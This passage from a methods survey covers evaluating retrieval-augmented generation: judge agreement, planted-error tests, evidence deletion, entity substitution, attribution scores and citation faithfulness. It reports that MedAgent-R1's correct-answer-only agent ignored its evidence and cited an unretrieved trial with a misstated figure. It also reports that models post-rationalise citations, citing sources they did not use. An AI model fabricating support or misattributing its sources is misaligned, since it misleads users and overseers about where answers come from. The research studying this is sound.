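RAGTruth and RAGChecker followed in 2024. RAGTruth is a set of human labels rather than a metric. Niu and colleagues collected answers, summaries and business descriptions from six language models, and annotators marked the parts that the source did not support. Other researchers use these labels to train and test checkers. RAGChecker, from a team at Amazon, splits both the model's answer and the reference answer into claims, so it can measure what the model's answer leaves out.

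*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares entailment-style models and language-model judges with human labels on four datasets of summaries. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries that a checker passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it catches, so random guessing scores 50%. One dataset, FaithBench, is deliberately hard because it uses 75 articles on which earlier checkers often disagreed.

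| Checker | What it judges at a time | Average of four datasets | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large (355 million parameters) | one claim | 65.2% | 62.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million parameters) | one claim | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | whole summary | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o with the RAGAS prompt | list of claims | 73.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o with its best prompt | whole summary | 77.4% | 62.5% |

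GPT-4o did best overall, but a model small enough to run on one graphics card came close. Splitting the text into claims helped several of the small models but not GPT-4o, whose prompts also differed in other ways. Splitting is still useful because it shows which claim is unsupported. These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models probably do better.

### FaithJudge and its leaderboard

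Tamber and colleagues work mostly at Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, and at the University of Waterloo. Their tool, FaithJudge, gives a language-model judge examples of what people counted as errors in other answers based on the same source. FaithBench contains ten summaries of each article, each written by a different model and annotated by people. To judge one summary, FaithJudge puts the other nine and their annotations in the prompt.

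With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, this raised balanced accuracy on FaithBench to 84.0%, from 68.8% for the best checker without examples. The judge caught 322 of the 396 summaries that contained a clear error and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 sound ones. The gain was smaller on RAGTruth's question-answering data, where balanced accuracy rose from 81.6% to 85.4%.

FaithJudge can score a new answer only if people have already annotated other answers to the same question from the same passages, so it can rank new models on a fixed set of items but can't score a new dataset or a live system. Its leaderboard uses summaries, question answering and business descriptions, and covered 30 models in the 2025 paper. Vectara's older leaderboard uses only summaries and the HHEM checker, and covered more than 160 models according to Tamber and colleagues. Among the ten models with human labels, the older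 leaderboard reversed the annotators' order for 16 of the 45 pairs, and FaithJudge reversed it for six.

The FaithJudge leaderboard's summarization tasks include the difficult FaithBench articles, and Tamber and colleagues dropped RAGTruth items for which none of the annotated answers contained an error. The leaderboard's error rates therefore do not estimate how often models make errors in ordinary use.

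### How far judges agree with people and with each other

Levy and colleagues used GPT-5.1 both to write answers and to judge them, so they needed to check its scores against human scores. Two annotators experienced in RAG evaluation scored 50 answers from 0 to 1, without seeing each other's scores or GPT-5.1's.

| Agreement on 50 answers | Two annotators | First annotator and GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
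| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Scores within 0.1 of each other | 80% | 54% |
| Scores within 0.2 of each other | 96% | 86% |

GPT-5.1 separated well-supported answers from badly supported ones much as people did, but its score for a single answer was often off by more than 0.1. Its correlation with the second annotator was 0.77. The 0.83 correlation was measured on only 50 answers, so the true value could plausibly be between about 0.72 and 0.90. Levy and colleagues also warn that the sample is too small to show whether GPT-5.1 ranks pipelines correctly.

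Other language models agreed with GPT-5.1 less than the annotators did. When Claude Opus 4.7 scored a different set of 220 answers under the same instructions, its scores had a correlation of only 0.44 with GPT-5.1's. This suggests that 0.83 was a favourable case, but it doesn't show that either model is a bad judge, because correlations tend to be lower when the answers are more alike in quality.

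Levy and colleagues also had language models compare 123 pairs of answers from different pipelines, mostly with similar support scores. 79% of the comparisons ended in a tie. The resulting ranking of 12 pipelines had a correlation of −0.36 with the ranking by support score, so small differences in support score are not a sound basis for choosing between similar pipelines.

Changing the judge can also remove a difference between two models. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests models on three-part questions, giving them reference material that often covers only some of the parts. A judge decides whether the model answered each covered part from the material alone and made no claim about the other parts. Mohammadi had two judges score the same responses.

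| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5, parts handled correctly | Llama 3.1 8B, parts handled correctly | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 44% | +10 points (+1 to +19) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% | 32% | −2 points (−11 to +8) |

Haiku's lead was already uncertain because the pilot has only 30 cases and the interval nearly reaches zero. Haiku may have favoured its own responses, but Sonnet also found many more unsupported additions in Llama's responses, so Haiku's general leniency as a judge probably explains most of the change.

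Many of the hard cases were about wording. For example, the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, but a response answered with a flat "no". Mohammadi labelled some responses by hand and agreed with the Haiku judge on 28 of 30 parts when the scoring rules had no category for a correct answer with an unsupported addition. After Mohammadi added that category, they agreed on only 18 of another 30, though some of the disagreements were Mohammadi's own mistakes. An agreement figure therefore applies only to the scoring rules used to measure it.

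### Testing judges with planted errors

Selvam and Ghosh planted errors themselves so that their main test would not rely on human labels. A language model changed one fact in every passage that contained it, for instance changing a 48% rise in the WNBA passage to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered from the altered passages. The same three models judged every answer against the original passages, without being told about the change. The altered passage fully supports an answer of 35%, but the original passage, which the judge sees, contradicts it.

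On the 275 questions whose alterations passed all the quality checks, the judges caught 85% of the answers that gave only the false fact and 67% of those that gave both the true and false versions. They missed 15% of the plain contradictions, which is a fairly high rate given that overstated wording should be harder to spot.

Selvam and Ghosh found no clear sign that models judge their own answers more leniently. When the three judges checked the same answer, the model that had written it detected planted errors at a rate 0.5 percentage points lower than the other two (95% interval: 2.7 lower to 1.7 higher). Comparing judges on the same answers matters because some models' answers are harder to judge than others.

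The judges also flagged many answers that had avoided the planted error. A reviewer examined 25 of these flags and found none that were definitely false alarms. In 22 cases, the judge had found a different, genuine error. For instance, one answer attributed a change in lease accounting to the wrong regulator. An answer key that lists only the planted errors therefore makes judges look less precise than they are, although this conclusion rests on one person's review.

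### When almost every answer is well supported

Judge validation becomes difficult when there are few unsupported answers to find. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, evaluated the question-answering system of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which declines to answer if its search returns nothing. Three annotators rated 100 responses for support on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.78, and agreement as measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01:

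$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If nearly every rating is a 5, chance produces little disagreement, so a few scattered 4s are enough to bring alpha to zero. The same annotators reached an alpha of 0.50 on whether the response answered the question, where the ratings were more spread out.

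Hussain and Nielbo therefore attribute the alpha of 0.01 to the narrow range of ratings rather than to real disagreement. This is only partly convincing. The annotators agreed that most responses were well supported, but the low alpha gives no evidence that they agreed on which ones were not, and comparing systems depends on those responses. Their average ratings still had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the automatic judge's, so the annotators may have differed mainly in how strict they were. Adding responses with known errors to the sample would show whether the annotators and the judge can find them.

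### Whether the passage is true

A support score takes the passages as given, so an answer that repeats a false passage scores 1. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that for fact-checking it matters more whether a claim is true than whether the passages contain it. Their method, FRANQ, estimates the two separately and combines them:

$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{supported}) \, P(\text{true} \mid \text{supported}) + P(\text{unsupported}) \, P(\text{true} \mid \text{unsupported})$$

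Suppose a claim has a 90% chance of being supported by the retrieved text. If the claim is 80% likely to be true when supported and 30% likely when unsupported, its estimated probability of being true is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

AlignScore estimates the probability that the passages support a claim. For short answers, FRANQ estimates the other two probabilities by having the model answer the question several times and measuring how much the answers agree. For claims in longer answers, it uses the probability that the model assigns to the claim's words. It keeps the passages in the prompt when estimating whether a supported claim is true and removes them for an unsupported one, because it assumes that unsupported claims come from the model's own knowledge. FRANQ then adjusts the estimates to fit a set of claims already labelled true or false.

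In Fadeeva and colleagues' experiments, FRANQ detected factual errors more accurately than existing methods. It should work well when a model picks the wrong fact from a true passage or invents something. But it would probably miss a clear falsehood in the passages. If a passage falsely describes Michael Shelley as a dentist, the model will tend to answer "dentist" every time, and FRANQ treats that consistency as a sign of truth.

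Labelling claims as true or false is also harder to automate than checking whether the retrieved text supports them. Fadeeva and colleagues first labelled claims using a version of GPT-4o with web search. About 90% of its "true" labels were correct, but only about 40% of its "false" or "unverifiable" labels were, so people had to review every claim with one of those two labels.

### Whether the answer is complete

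A model that copies the retrieved passages gets a perfect support score, as Tamber and colleagues acknowledge, even if the copied text doesn't answer the question. With the Danish encyclopedia's simplest search method, the automatic judge gave responses an average of 4.85 out of 5 for support but 3.73 for answering the question.

Answers with more support in the retrieved text aren't necessarily correct more often. In one of Levy and colleagues' tests, with 50,000 documents to search, a pipeline that repeatedly checked its own answers had a support score of 0.94 and an exact-match score of 7%, while a simpler pipeline scored 0.79 and 9%. Exact match penalises wordy answers, so these low scores overstate the number of errors, but they provide no evidence that the better-supported answers were more often right.

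Support scores can penalise a model for correctly saying that it lacks information. All 20 responses that Mohammadi scored with RAGAS got less than 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. RAGAS had counted statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported claims. Evaluators should therefore count refusals separately, and check the answer against a reference if they want to know what is missing.

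### Whether the model used the passage

The support score is the same whether the model took a fact from the passage or learned it in training. The score can reveal material from training only when the model adds something the passages lack, such as the name of Clark's team. Even then, a judge may pass the addition. FaithBench's annotators labelled additions "benign" if they were absent from the article but consistent with general knowledge, and FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84 summaries with that label. Asking the model for citations doesn't show where an answer came from, because the model can cite a fitting passage for an answer it learned in training.

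## Testing whether the answer changes when the evidence changes

An evaluator can test whether a model relies on its passages by changing them and asking the question again. Deleting the evidence, or replacing it with irrelevant text, shows whether the model needed it. Editing the answer inside a passage shows whether the model takes its answer from the text or from memory. A finer method keeps the answer fixed and measures how much less likely the model is to produce it when a particular passage is removed. None of these tests changes the trained model, unlike ablations that remove part of a training method.

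### Deleting or replacing the evidence

The evaluator runs each question with the original passages *D* and again with altered passages *D′*, keeping everything else the same. The usual score is the drop in accuracy. Another is the change rate, the share of the *N* questions whose answer differs between the two runs:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i(D) \neq a_i(D')]$$

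The share of answers that change when the evidence changes is often more informative than average accuracy, where gains and losses offset each other. Some answers will change after any edit to the prompt, so the evaluator should also delete an irrelevant passage and count how many answers change.

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran this test on medical agents built from Qwen2.5-7B. The agents search clinical guidelines, a database of medical facts and research abstracts, then write both a summary with citations and an answer. One version learned only by imitating worked examples. Two others went on to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards. One received a reward for any correct answer. The other, the full MedAgent-R1, received that reward only if every claim in its summary also followed from the text it cited.

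Rewarding the agent only for correct answers raised accuracy by 5 points over imitation, but the share of claims with no citation, or with one that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. In one case, the agent recommended the right diabetes drugs but wrote that a trial it had not retrieved had found a 38% reduction in major cardiovascular events. The trial actually found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths.

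Chen, Zhang and Cai tested whether an agent's answers depended on the evidence by replacing everything it retrieved with text retrieved for other questions. In another run, they made every search return a note that it had found nothing relevant.

| Training | Normal evidence | Irrelevant evidence | No evidence | Drop with irrelevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.64% | 61.25% | 57.88% | 8.39 points |
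| Reward for correct answers only | 74.56% | 69.38% | 67.75% | 5.18 points |
| Reward for correct answers with supported claims | 75.12% | 58.50% | 54.63% | 16.62 points |

They conclude that the agent rewarded only for correct answers largely ignores its evidence. All three versions started from the same model and probably have similar medical knowledge, so the difference is most likely in how they use the evidence. But part of the 16.62-point drop may come from caution, because the prompt tells agents to state when the evidence is insufficient, and the accuracy figures don't separate these responses from wrong answers.

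The scores with normal evidence also seem to come from the full test sets, not the 800 questions supposedly used in this test. No number of correct answers out of 800 gives 74.56%, and all three scores are identical to the agents' averages on the full test sets. The drops could therefore be off by a point or two. This doesn't affect the main comparison, because the two agents with reinforcement learning differed by 11 points when both had irrelevant evidence.

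Deleting the evidence hurt all three agents more than replacing it with text about another medical question. That text may occasionally help, or the note about finding nothing may have made the agents hesitate. Replacement keeps the prompt's length and format similar but adds a possible distraction, so both tests are worth running.

### Deleting the evidence in several rounds

A single deletion can leave other evidence in place, so Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) delete evidence repeatedly in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. Their fact-checking task gives a model a claim and a set of sentences. The model decides whether the sentences support the claim, refute it or don't give enough information, and lists the sentences it relied on. The evaluator deletes those sentences and asks again, for four rounds.

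Every claim in the test starts with enough evidence to settle it. A model that goes only by the evidence should therefore give the correct verdict at first and switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone. If *a*₀ is the initial accuracy and *a*ᵣ is the share of claims that still get the original correct verdict after round *r*, the three measures are:

$$\text{immediate sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

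$$\text{end-state retention} = 1 - \frac{a_4}{a_0}$$

$$\text{ideal offset} = 1 - \frac{a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4}{4}$$

Higher scores mean more dependence on the evidence for all three measures, including end-state retention, whose name suggests the opposite. The table shows results on FEVER, a dataset of claims about facts in Wikipedia.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
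|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 54.9% | 78.2% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2% | 98.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 43.8% | 67.9% | 62.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 10.8% | 11.0% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with deleted evidence | 95.7% | 99.1% | 99.99% | 99.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct verdict on 83.1% of claims before any evidence was deleted. It lost 43.8% of those correct verdicts after the first deletion, which left it correct on about 47% of claims. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy but made it far less sensitive to deletion. The fine-tuning data contained only claims that the evidence supported or refuted, so it did not train the model to recognize when the answer should be "not enough information".

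Deng and colleagues fixed this by adding copies of the training examples with the evidence removed and "not enough information" as the correct output. The near-perfect scores in the last row therefore come from a model trained on the same kind of example used in the test. On three datasets it hadn't trained on, its immediate sensitivity was still between 92% and 96%.

A model can also score low because it listed the wrong sentences as evidence. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B found only 69% of the annotated evidence sentences, so the first deletion left some of the evidence in place. Annotators had marked only enough sentences to settle each claim, and other sentences may contain the same evidence. Later rounds of deletion reduce this problem, but Llama still gave the correct verdict on about 27% of claims after the fourth round.

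A fact-checking model told to use only the evidence makes an error if it keeps its verdict after the evidence is removed. In ordinary question answering, keeping a correct answer isn't an error, because most users would want it even if it came from memory. As in the Shelley example, a model may also use a passage that it doesn't need. To test for this, the evaluator has to use a passage that contradicts the model's memory.

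### Editing the answer in the passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) developed entity substitution, the standard way to test whether a model's answer changes with the evidence, in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They selected questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaced every mention of the answer in the gold passage with another entity of the same type. In a question about whom the US fought in World War I, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage, but the model still answered "Germany".

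They score only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage. Each answer to the edited version is then the original answer, the substitute or something else. With *p*ₒ and *p*ₛ as the shares of original and substitute answers, the memorization ratio is:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the original nor the substitute, and these can be common. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, quote a result from the 2021 work in which the model gave the original answer 17% of the time, the substitute 47% of the time, and another answer 36% of the time. The ratio is 17/64, or 27%, which excludes that 36%. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these other answers and found that about a fifth were versions of the original or substitute that exact match had rejected, while nearly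 half were made up. For example, when an edited passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". An evaluator should therefore report the shares of original, substitute and other answers.

The 2021 work also found that larger models relied more on memory. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. But these models were trained with a single retrieved passage per question, which often lacked the answer, so they learned to rely less on passages. Chen, Zhang and Choi tested a model trained with 100 passages per question, at least one of which contained the answer 89% of the time, and found a ratio of only 3.6%.

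Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, used edited passages to test a way of making models follow the text more closely. FIDES needs no training. For each new token, it runs the model with and without the passage and combines the two sets of token scores:

$$z_t = (1 + \alpha_t)\, z_t^{\text{passage}} - \alpha_t\, z_t^{\text{no passage}}$$

FIDES favours tokens that the passage makes more likely. It sets the weight α for each token based mostly on how much the two runs' predictions and internal states differ, so it intervenes more on a name than on a word like "the".

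For the test, GPT-4 changed the answer in passages for PopQA and TriviaQA questions, such as making Ottawa the capital of Australia. Two annotators checked that each passage read naturally and clearly contradicted the original answer, which left 8,000 items per dataset. The score, context fidelity, is the share of answers that exactly match the edited answer.

| Model | PopQA, ordinary decoding | PopQA, FIDES | TriviaQA, ordinary decoding | TriviaQA, FIDES |
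|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 61.3% | 88.6% | 58.5% | 86.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 89.4% | 60.5% | 88.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 72.9% | 90.6% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.1% | 92.5% | 76.2% | 91.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 75.8% | 94.3% | 74.0% | 93.2% |

With ordinary decoding, LLaMA3-70B followed the edited passages slightly more often than LLaMA3-8B, so the 2021 trend of larger models relying more on memory did not recur here.

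Some answers that don't match the edited passage are ordinary errors rather than answers from memory. On Natural Questions, LLaMA3-8B with ordinary decoding scored 82% with unedited passages and 70% with edited ones. So it would have missed about 18% even without a conflict, because it misread the passage or worded its answer differently. Of the 30% it missed with edited passages, only the other 12 points are plausibly due to the conflict, which is why a substitution test needs a score on unedited passages for comparison.

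Some figures in *FIDES* are also hard to reconcile. On Natural Questions, the evaluation runs each example both with and without its edited passage. With an older decoding method called CAD, LLaMA3-8B scored 81.6% with passages, so its overall exact match should be at least half of that, or 40.8%, but the reported figure is 30.3%. The context fidelity scores may still be right, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution.

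Researchers can also use edited evidence to compare training methods. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) added search queries and results to models' pretraining text. Across eight question-answering datasets, these models were more likely than conventionally pretrained ones to follow evidence that contradicted established facts, even after both had the same further training on search.

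### Filtering for strong prior knowledge

Yu and colleagues kept only questions that a model could answer correctly without a passage. They started with about 12,000 candidates per dataset, and weak prior knowledge accounted for 38% of the rejections. The filter ensures a real conflict between the passage and the model's prior knowledge, but it also means that the score covers only questions the model could already answer.

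Suppose a model can correctly answer 300 of 1,000 questions from memory. Given edited passages, it follows them on 60% of those questions and 95% of the others, so it scores 84.5% overall and 60% when the data is filtered to the 300. The filtered score measures how often the passage overrides a remembered answer, while the unfiltered score also includes the many questions where the model had no competing answer. A method that helps only when the passage conflicts with a remembered answer will therefore show a much larger gain on filtered data than in ordinary use.

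The 2021 results show the effect of including questions that a model doesn't know. The memorization ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had appeared in the training data and 1.5% on those whose answers had not. The model probably had no remembered answer for most of the second group, so the lower ratio does not show that it trusted those passages more. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about ratios below 0.2, which can include questions whose original answer the model never knew.

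Requiring the model to answer correctly with the original passage doesn't solve this, because the answer may have come from that passage. A filter based on one model also doesn't work for another, because the two may have memorized different facts. The fairest approach is to filter separately for each model, using several runs without passages, and to report the unfiltered score as well.

### Unnatural edits and copying

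An edited passage can be so odd that a careful reader would doubt it. People who checked the edits made by Longpre and colleagues judged the replacement grammatical in 84% of cases, compared with 98% for the original text. They picked out the intended answer in 82% of cases, compared with 91% for the original. Even a perfect reader would therefore lose some points on edited passages.

Automatic editing is harder to control at a larger scale. For *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) started with 174,640 questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA and could edit 57% of them, producing 99,094 items. They chose replacement answers from a bank of 76,953 names, dates and other entities. Edits failed most often because the software didn't recognise the answer as a named entity, so the dataset provides little evidence about answers that are descriptions or common nouns.

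One passage in the dataset now reads "Soul was born David Richard Solberg in Amritsar, Illinois", and the same edit created a baseball team called the Amritsar White Sox. A model may answer "Chicago" because the edited passage makes no sense. In another example, the question is which island group uses the rufiyaa, and the expected answer is "Sri Lanka". The edited passage, as printed, still names the Maldives, so a model that answered from it would be marked wrong.

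A script checked 200 of the SQuAD items and passed them all, but it checked only that the new name was present, the old one was gone and the length was reasonable. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't test whether the text is natural. They also didn't filter for prior knowledge or test any models, so *Faithfulness-QA* can be used for experiments but doesn't yet provide evidence about how models behave.

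Even natural edits can't show whether a model understood a passage or copied from it. If a passage gives 1936 as the year the Buffalo Bills last won their division, a model could answer "1936" by understanding the sentence or by copying the only date it could find. Chen, Zhang and Choi tested this by changing the sentence around the answer, for example to say that the 1995 Bills "did not win". Given 100 passages with every answer sentence negated, the model still gave the original answer 71% of the time. That model dates from 2021, and current ones probably handle negation much better, but the check is easy to run and works well alongside substitution.

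### Measuring the effect of one document on the answer's likelihood

Deletion and editing show whether the final answer changed. A smaller effect, where a passage makes an answer more likely without deciding it, is visible only in the model's probabilities. The evaluator generates an answer *a* with all the passages, then deletes one passage *d*ᵢ and calculates how likely the model is to produce the same answer without it:

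$$\Delta_i = \log P_\theta(a \mid q, D) - \log P_\theta(a \mid q, D \setminus \{d_i\})$$

A positive score means the passage made the answer more likely. For an answer of several tokens, the log-likelihood is the sum of each token's log probability given the tokens before it. Each deletion needs only one pass through the text because the model doesn't have to write a new answer. However, the evaluator needs access to the probabilities.

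Here is an invented example using natural logarithms. The question is Michael Shelley's occupation, the answer is "singer-songwriter", and there are three passages.

| Deleted passage | Probability of the answer | Drop in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | |
| Biography of the musician | 0.20 | ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 |
| Biography of the mathematician | 0.90 | ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.12 |
| Unrelated article | 0.80 | 0 |

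The musician's biography makes the answer four times as likely. The mathematician's biography has a negative score because it favours a different answer.

*The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared deletion scores with methods that need less compute because they assume a model uses the passages most similar to the question. These similarity measures looked almost perfect when the useless passages came from unrelated searches, but two of them, including BM25, did no better than chance when the useless passages were on the same topic and lacked the answer. The deletion scores were almost unaffected. Any test of an attribution method should therefore include passages that are on topic but don't answer the question.

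Liu, Wang and colleagues also found that scores shrink as the number of passages grows, with an elasticity of −0.68. Doubling the number of passages multiplies the score by about 0.62 (2^−0.68), so scores can be compared only between prompts with the same number of passages.

A large drop in log-likelihood doesn't always mean that the model would change its answer. If an answer's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60, its log-likelihood drops by 0.50, but it is still the most likely answer. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 gives a larger drop, 0.69, for an answer that the model was already unlikely to give.

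### When several passages contain the answer

When passages repeat each other, deleting them one at a time can make a model look independent of its evidence even if its answer depends heavily on those passages together. Suppose the prompt in the Shelley example also contains a second biography of the musician, which raises the probability of "singer-songwriter" from 0.80 to 0.85. Deleting either biography brings the probability back to 0.80, so each has a score of 0.06. Deleting both lowers it to 0.20, a drop of 1.45 in log probability.

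Such repetition is common in real search results. Chen, Zhang and Choi found that the answer to a Natural Questions item appeared, on average, in 16.7 of the 100 retrieved passages. When they edited a random quarter of the passages containing the answer, only 8% of the model's answers changed. Editing the quarter ranked highest by the retriever or the model's attention changed about 30% of answers. When they edited a random half, the model still gave the original answer 52% of the time and gave the substitute answer 25% of the time. When they edited every passage containing the answer, the model gave the original answer only 2% of the time.

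They attribute the preference for the original answer in the half-edited case partly to memory, which is plausible because the same number of passages supported each answer. The preference may also have arisen because the original passages were internally consistent, while the details in an edited passage could conflict with the new name.

An evaluator should delete or edit all the passages that support an answer at the same time, to avoid underestimating how much the answer depends on them. Searching for the answer string finds most of these passages but misses paraphrases and passages that only imply the answer. With multi-hop questions, the risk is overestimating dependence, because deleting either of two necessary passages can change the answer. Each passage then gets a high score, and adding the scores would count the same effect twice.

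## Testing whether citations and stated reasoning show what the model used

Most users see a single answer and can't delete a passage and ask again, so they have to rely on the system's own account of its sources, such as citations or written reasoning. That account can misrepresent where the answer came from even if every statement in it is true. Researchers test it by changing the evidence and checking whether the citations or reasoning change as they should.

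### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. An entailment model can check for support, but testing whether the document affected the statement requires an experiment.

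In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that fact. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document. If the answer came from the model's training and the model then looked for a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalisation. It can also produce wrong citations, such as one to a document that mentions only Berlin's nightlife.

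Two testable predictions follow from the definition. If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it another way. If someone adds irrelevant text elsewhere and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested the second prediction on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered questions from NQ using five retrieved passages. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and ran the question again. The phrase alone is not a claim, so they took a citation to the altered document as a sign of post-rationalisation.

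The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. When it did, the model cited the altered document for the phrase 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but not cited in the first answer, and 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else.

The experiment's 57% figure is the rate at which one model, Command R+, cited a document that the experimenters had altered to attract a citation. It does not estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, although the paper's abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the figure as a fact about current RAG systems. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so it may have added the altered document while keeping the original citation. The experimenters did not run a comparison without the planted phrase.

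### A reproduction with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added the missing control. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop the original citation to cite the altered passage.

The model first answers from five passages. A script then takes one sentence of the answer, picks the four consecutive words with the most characters, and appends them to a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite. The model answers again, and the script checks whether the new sentence that best matches the old one cites the altered passage.

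In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage from the article on Ledger. The script added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the Ledger passage was still in the prompt.

The attributable rate is the part of the citation rate that the planted words account for:

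$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

In this main version of the test, the second term is always zero because removing the four words restores the original prompt. The model always picks the most likely next token, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning from the same base model. The training rewarded all three for correct final answers and one of them, R-Search, for steps in its search as well, but it rewarded none of them for accurate citations.

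| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (information-seeking questions) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (answers from web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

For the base model, 52 of 371 citations moved on NQ and 25 of 864 on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan report that about one citation in seven moved on the three Wikipedia-based datasets, though the combined counts are closer to one in eight. For 37% of the NQ questions, all five passages came from the same document, so some of the moved citations would still lead a reader to the right article. The low rates on RAGTruth may be due to its web text or its longer answers, and they show that a model's rate on one dataset can't be assumed to hold on others.

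None of the agents did detectably better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was 3.0 points worse (95% interval: 1.2 to 4.8). But the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when it was about seven points or more. On NQ, an improvement of that size would halve the base model's rate, so the test could easily miss a reduction of a quarter or a third. The results rule out a large improvement on the datasets with high rates, but not a modest one.

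The agents also had to answer at once from fixed passages, whereas they normally run their own searches over several turns. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the two models' rates cover different sets of questions. The comparison also lacked a version trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, which would be needed to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

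### When the control rate is 100%

In another version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The citation rate without planting was therefore 100%. After planting, 79% to 90% of the base model's new answers cited the passage at least once. The attributable rate was negative, between −10 and −21 points, so the high citation rate after planting is not evidence of widespread post-rationalisation.

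Counting only citations for the sentence that supplied the words gives a control rate of almost zero and an attributable rate of 11% to 20%. This is evidence of an effect, but the raw rate of 79% to 90% was not. The 100% control rate doesn't account for the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found in a similar test, because they describe counting citations only for the planted phrase.

The negative rates also point to a weakness in the main test. Adding four words to a passage made the model stop citing it in 10% to 21% of cases, so small edits can disturb citations for reasons unrelated to post-rationalisation. A control with no edit can't separate the effect of the claim's words from the effect of editing the passage. Appending four unrelated words to the same passage would be a better control.

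A third version gives stronger evidence that the planted words themselves affect what the models cite. Khan and Bhuyan replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question. Without the planted words, the four models cited this passage in 17 of 7,625 cases. With them, the base model's attributable rate was 2% to 11%, depending on the dataset.

### Whether a moved citation was unfaithful to begin with

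If a citation moves after planting, the original may still have been faithful. In the Joker example, the model may have taken Ledger's name from the article about him and then chosen its citation by looking for matching words. The original citation would then meet all three of Wallat and colleagues' conditions, even though planted text can easily change which passage the model cites. Planting changes only a passage the model did not cite for the claim, so it doesn't show whether the cited passage affected the answer.

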